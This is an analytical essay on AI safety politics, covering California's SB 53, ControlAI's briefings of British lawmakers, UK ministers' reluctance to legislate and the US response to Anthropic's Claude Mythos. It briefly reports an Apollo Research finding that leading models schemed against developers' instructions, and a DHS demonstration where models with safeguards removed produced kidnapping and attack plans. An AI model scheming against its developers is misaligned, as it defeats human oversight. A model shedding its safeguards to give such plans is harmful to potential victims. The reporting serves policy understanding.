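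These examples support a narrower conclusion than Green's. People remember tobacco and fossil fuels because the warnings were right, and a fair sample would include feared harms that never happened. Both industries also had the evidence and hid it, while some of the most important facts about AI may not be known to anyone yet. The history therefore strongly supports making companies disclose what they know, but gives weaker support for assuming that the worst forecasts are true. The expert group itself declined to assume that AI companies had the same motives.

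Acting too early also has drawbacks. The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which the California group quotes, warns that measures based on limited evidence might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". A rule may also lock in a poor way of measuring danger or drive small companies out of the market. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI mean little because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to first establish what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. His firm has money at stake, but the question is a good one, and the California group also recommends asking it.

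Casper and colleagues accept part of this. They distinguish "substantive" rules, which cover what developers may do with AI, from "process" rules, which cover how they do it, and concede that poor understanding can justify delaying a ban. But they think poor understanding is also a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner, since those rules produce the missing evidence. They propose 15 goals, including registering models, assessing risks, documenting security measures, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

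A small calculation with invented numbers shows when this works. Suppose a strict rule costs society 20 and prevents a loss of 100 if a danger is real, and that the chance of the danger being real is 10%. Adopting the rule now is worth

0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10,

so a sensible government would refuse. Now suppose that a reporting rule costs 1 and would reveal a real danger in time. The government could then adopt the strict rule only if it needed to, and the plan as a whole would be worth

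0.1 × (100 − 20) − 1 = 7.

To break even, the plan needs the reports to reveal a real danger in time only one time in eight. It fails if companies hide important information or if there is no clear sign of danger before a catastrophe.

Companies may also fear that reports will lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded people that stricter rules were needed, which is how evidence-based policy is meant to work. Their reply is convincing when readers are honest, but politicians can misuse what a company discloses.

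The two camps ended up with similar positions in California. Casper and colleagues had criticised an earlier article on evidence-based policy for making vague recommendations and for not disclosing some authors' business interests, including Li's. Li and some of her co-authors then worked on the California report, which called for transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. SB 53 adopted all three but did not require outside assessments, although the experts had stressed that companies' claims need independent checks. The law therefore depends heavily on the companies' own accounts. Because companies can be fined for breaking their published promises, they also have a reason to promise less.

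### When AI bills become partisan

Newsom, Wiener and Lofgren are all Democrats, so the fight over SB 1047 took place largely within one party. In Congress and many other states, an AI safety bill also needs Republican votes. Jacobson and colleagues studied when such bills get those votes. In December 2021, they followed up the email experiment on legislators' attention by inviting 7,355 state legislators to take a survey. Only 129 responded, from 44 states, and none was from California.

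Of the legislators who replied, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. About three in four Democrats and seven in ten Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But 67% of Democrats favored formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, and 65% of Democrats thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits, compared with 29% of Republicans. These percentages are rough, since only about 43 Democrats took part, and legislators who answer a survey on AI may care about it more than their colleagues do.

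Jacobson and colleagues also traced four laws through their hearings and votes:

- In Idaho in 2019, a Republican proposed that software used to decide whom to release before trial should be shown to be free of bias. Opponents disputed that there was any racial bias. The sponsor dropped that requirement and kept public access to information about the software, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. The bail industry, which the software threatened, had helped to draft it.
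- In Illinois in 2019, both parties supported making employers get applicants' consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race.
- In Colorado in 2021, a bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms set insurance companies against civil rights groups and passed on a party-line vote.
- In Colorado in 2022, a bill restricting facial recognition by schools and the police won some Republican support. Six academics testified for it and only two witnesses testified against it.

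Transparency bills did well with both parties, while bills that raised the issue of racial discrimination tended to divide them. Colorado's facial recognition law was stricter than its insurance law but won more Republican support, so leniency alone does not explain the results. Who opposed a bill and how well they were organised seem to have mattered about as much as its content. The study covers only bills that became law, so it cannot show why others failed.

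SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, resembles the measures that both parties accepted. Jacobson and colleagues warn that such agreement can be shallow. Republicans may accept a disclosure rule because they hope no others will follow, while Democrats may accept it because they expect more. SB 53's finding that "additional legislation may be needed" would not reassure those Republicans.

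### SB 53 in 2026 and the federal challenge

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties were easy to introduce because the leading developers already published safety frameworks, and the law accepts a model's existing technical report if it contains the required information. DellaVigna and colleagues found a similar pattern in American cities, which were much more likely to adopt a change to a letter they already sent than one that required a new letter. New York's governor had signed a comparable law in December 2025.

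The law's effect on safety is still hard for outsiders to judge. Developers report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and these reports are exempt from public records requests. The office's first anonymised summary and the attorney general's first report on whistleblowers are both due from 1 January 2027.

In May 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. In December Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to draft a bill for Congress that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state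 law, so the administration still needed court rulings or an act of Congress.

Supporters of a single national rule argue that companies cannot sensibly follow fifty different state rules. California's legislature apparently agrees with the reasoning, because SB 53 stops cities and counties from adopting new rules on the same subject. Newsom accepted the argument conditionally, encouraging the legislature in his signing message to align California's law with any future federal standards as long as it kept the "high bar" set by SB 53. The law already lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents.

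A federal law that cancelled state rules without replacing them would not meet his condition. The expert group's history of tobacco describes a precedent in which weaker federal regulation overrode states that wanted to do more.

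## Briefing British parliamentarians on extinction risk

California's legislature passed both of Wiener's bills, so the outcome depended on one governor. In Britain, the obstacle came before any vote on a bill. By May 2026, 125 legislators had publicly supported binding rules for the most powerful AI systems, but in December the government had still not introduced a bill to establish those rules.

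These legislators signed a statement drafted by ControlAI, a non-profit that began briefing lawmakers in November 2024. The group tells them that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cause human extinction. At first, people told the group that no politician would sign something so strongly worded.

### Seventy meetings

Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons, a similar share sat in the unelected House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She reached many of them by writing to strangers and following up "relentlessly", as she recounts in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

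She estimates that 80 to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, and had mostly used ChatGPT for small tasks such as help with a speech. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords have none. Hardly any office had anyone with much time to study AI. Several politicians said that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and they welcomed a 45-minute meeting where they could ask "silly questions" about the risks. Schiff and Schiff found that American legislatures with fewer staff responded less to emailed material on AI. A meeting may suit such offices better because it requires no reading.

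García Martínez soon decided not to begin by saying that AI could cause extinction, because politicians would ask how and she lacked the standing to convince them. Instead, she handed over the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction, with its list of signatories. She explained who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were and pointed out the heads of the leading AI companies. Some politicians noticed that Bill Gates had signed too. She then explained why the signatories were worried.

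Her method relied on politicians deciding whom to trust, as Cairney and Zahariadis would expect. This is a fragile way to convince someone. A list of signatories leaves out the experts who declined to sign, and a politician who believes the claim because of Hinton may stop believing it after meeting an equally eminent sceptic.

García Martínez also argued that AI developers should have to prove their systems are safe, just as engineers must show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load and drug companies must test a medicine before selling it. The weak premise is that AI is similar enough to bridges and drugs for the same rule to work. Engineers know how bridges fail and have agreed tests for them, but nobody has an agreed test that would prove an advanced AI system safe, so a duty to prove it could amount to a ban. ControlAI would probably accept a ban, but a politician who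 had only agreed that AI should be treated like medicine might not.

### The objections she heard

Some parliamentarians suspected that technology executives were exaggerating the danger to attract investment. García Martínez, who calls this a fair concern, answered that scientists with no such interest had given the same warning, that Hinton had left Google to speak freely, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

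Others had seen nothing that looked dangerous. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" With these people, she found real examples of worrying behaviour more useful than theory. She often cited a study by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The study showed that leading models could scheme against their developers' instructions in experiments.

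One parliamentarian trusted companies to stop in time, because "that is what boards are for!" The briefer would ask in response whether boards always prevent harm. Some people also assumed that a system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme. She explained that it only needs to work out that its developer's plan conflicts with its goal.

The hardest objection came from people who thought regulation was hopeless. They asked how governments would manage something as powerful as AI if they could not even get videos of suicides off the internet. García Martínez replied that this was a reason to act before companies released the technology. Her answer does not address Britain's limited power over foreign companies. Britain struggles to control social media partly because foreign companies run it, and foreign companies also build the leading AI models. Ministers later gave much the same reason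 for not legislating.

### What the totals can show

About one in three of the parliamentarians she briefed agreed to support the campaign publicly. Later, in March 2026, ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti (2026), put the British rate at about one in two and the number of supporters at more than 110. An outside assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, counted 125 supporters by 5 May, from more than 160 meetings. Of the supporters, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the two chambers, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. In July Fortune still gave the number as more than 125, and named Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the Lords, as the campaign's leader there.

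ControlAI has since taken the same approach abroad, and says it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany. Miotti credits its work with prompting a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. In Washington, where it started in mid-2025, ControlAI says it has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and staff. It counts members and staff together, so it is hard to tell how many members it has met. It also says that citizens have used its help to send their representatives over 195,000 messages.

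All of these are a campaigner's own figures, and even the outside assessment took its data from ControlAI. They are also hard to reconcile, because 125 supporters from about 160 meetings would be a rate of nearly four in five, not one in two. Some meetings may have included several politicians, and a few people signed after receiving emails from constituents.

Unlike Zelizer, ControlAI had no comparison group, because it gave much the same pitch to everyone who would meet it. The meetings probably caused most of the signatures, since few politicians sign a statement that nobody has shown them. But the figures cannot show whether opening with extinction worked better than opening with fraud, cyberattacks or child safety would have. Politicians who agree to a meeting about AI risk are also likely to be more sympathetic than those who ignore the email.

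Signing also carried fairly little political risk. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* states that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks Britain to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation". Labour MPs who signed were asking the government to keep a commitment from their party's manifesto.

### The promised bill

In February 2024, Peter Kyle said that a Labour government would legally require AI companies to share their test data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. The party's manifesto that summer promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won the election in July, and Kyle became technology secretary.

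The commitment then weakened. In the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for a parliamentary session, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". UKTN (2024) noted at the time that this was not an explicit commitment to a bill. People expected a draft by the end of the year, but none appeared. About 20 months after the speech, Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* criticised the government for not even having held a consultation. The next King's Speech, in 2026, did not mention an AI bill, as IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* reported.

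In February 2025 Kyle, the minister responsible for the bill, told a security conference in Munich that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". García Martínez quotes the speech in her briefings. Kyle therefore shared ControlAI's main worry before most of its supporters signed, but he did not publish a bill. Persuading more parliamentarians of the danger could not supply what was missing, because the person with the power to act was already persuaded.

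ControlAI had worked with parliamentary lawyers on a full draft bill, presented it to 10 Downing Street, and also briefed the prime minister's office. In Kingdon's terms, there was a recognised problem and a ready proposal, but the political willingness was missing.

### What a backbencher or a peer can do

A British government with a majority in the Commons faces few obstacles to passing laws, because it controls most of the parliamentary timetable and its own MPs usually vote for its bills. If the cabinet had wanted an AI law, it could probably have passed one within a year. Other legislators can pass very little without the government's support. ControlAI's supporters include about 46 MPs, roughly 7% of the Commons, and 32 members of the devolved legislatures, who have no vote at Westminster.

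Backbenchers, the MPs who hold no government post, can force ministers to discuss a subject. Iqbal Mohamed, an MP from Yorkshire, secured a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025. The transcript in Parallel Parliament's *AI safety* (2025) records that the minister thanked him and then turned to growth, new AI zones and investment in computing power. The Lords held two debates on superintelligence the following month.

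An MP can also introduce a private member's bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced one that ControlAI had drafted to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and beyond. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law, because Parliament sets aside little time for them. An opponent can often stop one by talking until the time runs out. The bill gave the campaign some publicity and a text that people could criticise, but was unlikely to achieve much more.

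Amending a bill that the government already wants is more promising. In early 2026 one of ControlAI's supporters proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, it was the first proposed British legislation to recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. The amendment defined superintelligent AI partly as systems that can "escape human oversight" and "upend international stability". That is a poor legal definition, because it identifies systems by the damage they could do, and a regulator would need to know which systems the law covered before they caused harm. But the bill it would amend was likely to pass.

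Members of the Lords have more influence over details than over whether the government legislates. They can amend a bill and send it back, and can delay most bills by about a year, but the elected Commons can eventually overrule them. They are most useful to a campaign when ministers want a bill quickly and would rather accept a change than argue about it.

MPs can also investigate. On 18 November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which oversees the business department, published a report on AI safety, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee, whose members are Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs, found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI and listed ten gaps. For example, the government cannot insist on seeing a model before release, require companies to report serious incidents, or stop a dangerous model from going on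 sale. The committee called for a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside narrower rules and an international convention. Ministers have to answer such a report but do not have to follow its recommendations.

### Why ministers have not legislated

In autumn 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material in Britain risks being sued by the copyright owners, but that is not a ban on training. Even if Narayan were right about the law,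 British people would not be protected from systems that companies build elsewhere.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the BBC a stronger reason on 6 December, saying that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it regulated frontier AI by law. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, and said that no single country could pass such a law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

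Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical specialists, tests new models before companies release them. The companies allow this voluntarily, and officials fear that a new regulator could make the institute lose its early access. That access produces useful warnings. For example, the institute recently found that two OpenAI tools could complete its hardest hacking test in five hours. If companies responded to a law by sharing less, the government might know less about the danger.

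The committee used the same facts to argue for legislation. Because access is voluntary, a company can withdraw it at any time, and nothing obliges the company to act on what the institute finds. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, says that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The Online Safety Act of 2023 is a precedent, since it imposes duties on American social media companies and the largest ones still operate in the country. The comparison is imperfect, however, because a social network loses its British users if it leaves, while an AI company could hold back its newest model for a few months and keep selling the older ones.

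Reynolds's other claim, that no single country could pass such a law, is too strong. California passed one, SB 53, although most of the companies are based there and the law requires little that they were not already doing. He is right that a British law could not stop a company in San Francisco or Beijing from building superintelligence. The committee says that most of the leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction. An MP could accept everything García Martínez said about extinction and still conclude that a British law would do little to prevent it. The case for a British law is stronger if it aims to protect people in Britain from unsafe products, or to give the government something to propose to other countries. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to work towards a "global code" on AI.

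Ministers' reasons have changed. In 2024 they promised a law, in 2025 they talked mainly about growth, and in 2026 they said first that a law was unnecessary and then that it might be harmful. These changes suggest that no single stated reason was decisive. A wish to avoid a quarrel with American companies and the American government would explain most of them. Campaigners quoted in TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* believe American resistance is shaping British policy, and Reynolds's worry about access is consistent with this.

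Jonathan Berry (Viscount Camrose), who was AI minister in the Conservative government, is the most relevant former minister to have spoken up. He now supports ControlAI and wants systems that pose existential risks to have off-switches and independent oversight. His experience makes him better informed than most supporters. But the government he served in preferred to wait and see, and he no longer has to answer to the Treasury about growth or to the foreign secretary about relations with Washington.

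### Safety measures in a cyber bill

The government did act on parts of the problem. In May 2026, after the alarm over Claude Mythos, an MP asked whether ministers would change the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. A minister replied that they would keep it "under review", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

By October Narayan had taken further steps. His written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), announced plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm and extended a programme that had used AI to find and address 1,352 security flaws in government software. He was also considering changing the cyber bill so that operators would understand and guard against "AI cyber and loss of control risks", for instance by reporting near misses.

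In the middle of that month the government proposed a new clause for the bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it, Britain will have some legal power over frontier developers even though it has never had an AI bill. The clause is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's remarks seven weeks later, unless the government wants the power to test some models but not a duty on companies to have every model tested.

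ControlAI's supporters had tried to amend the same bill months earlier, and may have helped establish it as a suitable place for rules on AI. This evidence doesn't justify giving them much of the credit, because between March and October officials had also seen what Mythos could do and read reports of AI agents breaking into government systems.

### The case for leading with extinction

People who want governments to control AI disagree about whether ControlAI's approach is right. Miotti's best argument is that governments will only commit the money, diplomacy and years of attention that preventing superintelligence would need if they understand what is at stake. A minister who worries about deepfakes will support a rule against them but has no reason to go further. A politician who adopts a safety rule without knowing its real purpose may also drop it as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

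Campaigners who believe that AI could kill everyone also have a reason to be honest about it, because a politician who later learns that they talked about something else may stop trusting them. ControlAI is strict about this. In the United States it refuses to support moratoriums on data centres, although these are popular, because they would not stop anyone from building superintelligence elsewhere.

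In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about the harms AI is already causing. This is evidence against critics' frequent claim that talk of extinction distracts people from those harms.

ControlAI shows politicians a YouGov poll it commissioned, in which 79% of British respondents supported creating an AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems were safe before release. These results support ControlAI's approach less than they appear to. Neither is about extinction, so a campaigner focused on fraud could cite them just as well. People also readily support safety rules in polls that mention no drawbacks, so their answers are weak evidence of how they will vote.

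### The case for harms that voters already feel

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a broad movement built on concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. It cites a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll in which extinction came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that organised groups of voters will shape the result. People who care only about extinction are too few to have much influence on their own.

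The best British evidence for this view comes from a 2026 randomised trial by the research group Social Change Lab. In the trial, 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. Environmental damage motivated people most and was set at 100 on an index, on which job losses scored 58 and extinction scored 14. The scores compare the harms with each other and are not percentages of people who would act.

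The trial and ControlAI's results are compatible because a voter reading a short text alone is in a different position from an MP who has 45 minutes with two briefers and a list of Nobel laureates. Leading with extinction may therefore work in a private meeting but fail to get voters to pressure the government. Results from ControlAI's own mailing list also suggest this. Its British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians and journalists, which produced an estimated five to ten of the 125 supporters.

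The Online Safety Act shows what a cause with wide public support can achieve. Molly Russell, a schoolgirl, died in 2017 after seeing large amounts of online material about suicide and self-harm. Her father and other bereaved parents campaigned for years, and Parliament passed the Act in 2023. Opponents have attacked it ever since, but few politicians want to be seen weakening protection for children.

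Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy whom Transformer also interviewed, fears that a broad movement would drop extinction risk from its demands, since causes that attract many supporters do not necessarily make good policy. A law on chatbots for teenagers could pass with everyone's support and do nothing about the development of superintelligence. McCoy would answer that a law is even less likely to address extinction risk if the people campaigning on it have no allies.

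### Aims that ministers already hold

Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, treats political interest as rising and falling. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, she accepts that advocates should try to increase it with better arguments, but thinks this has limits and that they should also look for measures that both reduce the risk from AI and serve an aim the government already has. She suggests using AI to develop vaccines, which appeals to ministers who want growth and would help against an engineered pandemic. Better monitoring of AI would help both national security and innovation policy, and planning for a major AI-enabled cyberattack makes sense whatever one thinks about extinction. Meanwhile, advocates should draft stricter rules so that they are ready when there is a chance to pass them.

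She insists that the other aim must be genuine. If an advocate presents a safety rule as a growth policy but doesn't believe it is one, they are misleading the minister and will probably be found out.

The British government's actions in 2026 look a lot like Whittlestone's list. The government kept its testing institute, strengthened its cyber defences and started planning for incidents with AI agents. It attached the strongest new powers to a bill about hospitals and water companies. The resemblance may only show that she understood what governments find easy, not that anyone followed her advice. Her approach is also limited, because some measures serve no aim that ministers already hold. If preventing extinction would require companies to stop building more powerful systems, overlap with cyber security will not produce that rule. So Whittlestone wants advocates to keep making the larger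 argument too, though she doubts that one organisation could do everything.

### The end of expert access

In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht says he thinks sending experts to brief politicians is out of date. It worked on Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded Britain's AI institute and hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023, because politicians then knew that they did not understand AI. They wanted someone to explain it, and the experts who did so could add their own warnings. Leicht argues that politicians now think they understand AI, even when they don't. They can also look up which side an expert took on SB 1047, so experts no longer seem neutral.

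García Martínez's meetings are evidence against part of Leicht's argument. In early 2025, when Leicht was describing politicians who no longer wanted explanations, García Martínez was meeting dozens who did, and a list of experts impressed them. But they were mostly backbenchers and peers. Leicht is more convincing about the people who make decisions. Kyle, Narayan and Reynolds had all heard the warnings and had an institute full of experts to consult, but they put other things first.

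More fundamentally, Leicht argues that safety advocates have nothing politicians need. People tell pollsters that they support regulation, but do not name AI when asked which issues matter most to them. No large party has made it a central cause. Many of the proposed measures are also expensive or politically difficult, so they cannot pass quietly with support from both sides. He argues that renaming "AI safety" as "AI security" won't help if the requests stay the same, because officials will notice. He also warns against easy victories such as minor state laws, which achieve little and give opponents examples of bad regulation.

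He was writing mainly about the United States, and he is clearer about what to avoid than what to do. An advocate who avoids briefings, rebranding, minor laws and alliances with other causes has few options left. His scepticism about small wins is also hard to reconcile with the cyber bill, a modest measure on another subject that may give Britain its first powers over frontier developers.

Leicht considered whether an accident might change politicians' priorities, but he thought it unwise to count on one because AI might go well until it went catastrophically wrong. He did not discuss the possibility that a company would show officials a dangerous capability before anyone had used it to do great harm.

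## Claude Mythos and the US government's change of course

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic showed officials a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them. It announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April but did not release it to the public. Less than three weeks earlier, the White House had published a framework for AI legislation that aimed to give American companies largely free rein, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* By the end of June, the White House had ordered officials to design a way of examining powerful models before release, forced two Anthropic models offline and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of one of its models.

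The Trump administration had seemed especially unlikely to do this. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and Vice President Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, complained of a "doomer industrial complex". When the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". A year later, Lutnick signed the letter that took Anthropic's models off the market.

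### The model Anthropic held back

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable tool. Boak and O'Brien (2026) report in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said Mythos was not a "special model". He expected other companies to have similar systems within a few months, and freely downloadable Chinese models to catch up a year or so later. His warning therefore came with a deadline and an obvious task, which was to fix the software before then.

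Some people in the industry suspected a marketing ploy, since calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises how good it is. Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, judged the hacking risk "more on the real side", because a model that gets better at writing code should also get better at finding bugs. His judgment is better evidence than an ally's praise because he had often accused Anthropic of scaring people for advantage.

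Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes a "step up" over earlier systems, mostly in simulated attacks that required many steps in a row. The institute said Mythos could exploit poorly defended systems, a more limited claim than some of the alarm suggested.

### How large the jump was

Breaking into a computer system takes two skills: finding a flaw and then working out how to use it. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, looked at them separately in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026)

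For the second skill, it combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The sceptics who had found little difference between the two models were relying on results from an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

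The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was about 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the partners were also searching much harder, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily inspected piece of software that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's main advantage in this area was probably that it wasted less of people's time on false alarms and trivial bugs.

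Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) had argued in May that the alarm went too far, though one person it quoted said Mythos needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, which would help less skilled attackers.

A seven-month lead means that ordinary progress would have produced a model as good at exploiting flaws by about November 2026. Dean Ball, who drafted much of Trump's AI Action Plan in 2025, says he had expected models with frightening hacking skills in late 2025 or early 2026. Officials could have prepared based on that forecast, but they mostly waited until a company had built such a model.

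### The banks and the White House

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and models like it. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) gives the day as Tuesday, 7 April, and adds that many of the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting. (GZERO Media dates it three days later, which is about when the press reported it.) The meeting does not rest on anonymous sources alone, because Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed it on Fox News, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026)

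The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Trump had written in February that his administration would not do business with it again. But the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, arranged to meet Dario Amodei on 17 April, and afterwards the White House called the talks "productive and constructive". Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that the administration wanted wider access to the model.

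### A demonstration for the House

Members of Congress were worried too. At a House roundtable on 16 April, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Dave Min's office. Rob Atkinson, who had called the mood of 2023 a tech panic, told members that he didn't think AI would kill them, but that they should fund safety research seriously.

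Six days later, a counterterrorism research centre of the Department of Homeland Security let House members question AI models with their safeguards removed. Nickel (2026) describes the closed session in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI*. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. The centre had also asked two models, one with safeguards and one without them, to plan a terrorist attack. The model with safeguards refused, and the other produced a plan.

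This was a demonstration, like the box of test tubes that Rocco Casagrande took to the White House in 2023. It had two advantages over the box. Members typed their own questions, so they had less reason to suspect a trick, and they could see what safeguards do by comparing the answers with the ordinary model's. But nobody showed that the plans would work, or that they contained more than a determined person could find in a library. One congressman was struck that the models would explain how to make a nuclear bomb, but the hardest part of making one is getting the fissile material.

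The session alarmed the members who attended. Andy Ogles of Tennessee said that Congress was "light years behind", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Several members said that AI needed guardrails. However, somebody had already stripped the guardrails from the models in the demonstration, and Ogles noted that most of the tools were easy to get. The demonstration therefore did not point to the policy that the White House was about to adopt, because a government review of new models before release does not reach altered copies already in circulation.

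OpenAI and Anthropic gave the committee's staff separate classified briefings that week. In May, Anthropic executives showed members Mythos working through software vulnerabilities live, according to GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). This showed members the capability that worried the Treasury, although Anthropic, which built Mythos, ran the demonstration.

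### An order cancelled and revived

In early May, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to their models so that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, could test them. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described a White House preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models. The administration could act quickly because Biden's officials had founded the institute and Trump's had kept it.

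Officials also drafted an executive order, and the White House invited the heads of the leading companies to watch Trump sign it on 21 May. About three hours before the ceremony, when some guests were already flying in, the White House called it off. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Sacks had phoned Trump that morning, "unbeknownst to anybody", as one official put it. He reportedly warned that a voluntary review could turn into compulsory licensing and help China catch up. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it".

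Sacks no longer held his White House post and had no formal power to block the order, but for twelve days he in effect had a veto. According to Lawfare, officials then cut the time the government could take to examine a model from 90 days to 30. Trump signed the order on 2 June. One source had told reporters that Trump simply hated regulation, but his willingness to sign once the review period was shorter suggests that he objected at least partly to the delay to companies.

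### What the June order set up

Most of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerned the government's own defences. It told agencies to protect their networks, hire more cyber specialists and help operators of critical infrastructure get better tools. It also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies would coordinate finding and repairing software flaws.

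The provisions on new models work in three steps. First, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive American ones, decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The benchmark is classified. Next, a developer can ask whether its model meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Finally, the developer and the government jointly choose those partners, so that the partners can strengthen important systems before a wider release.

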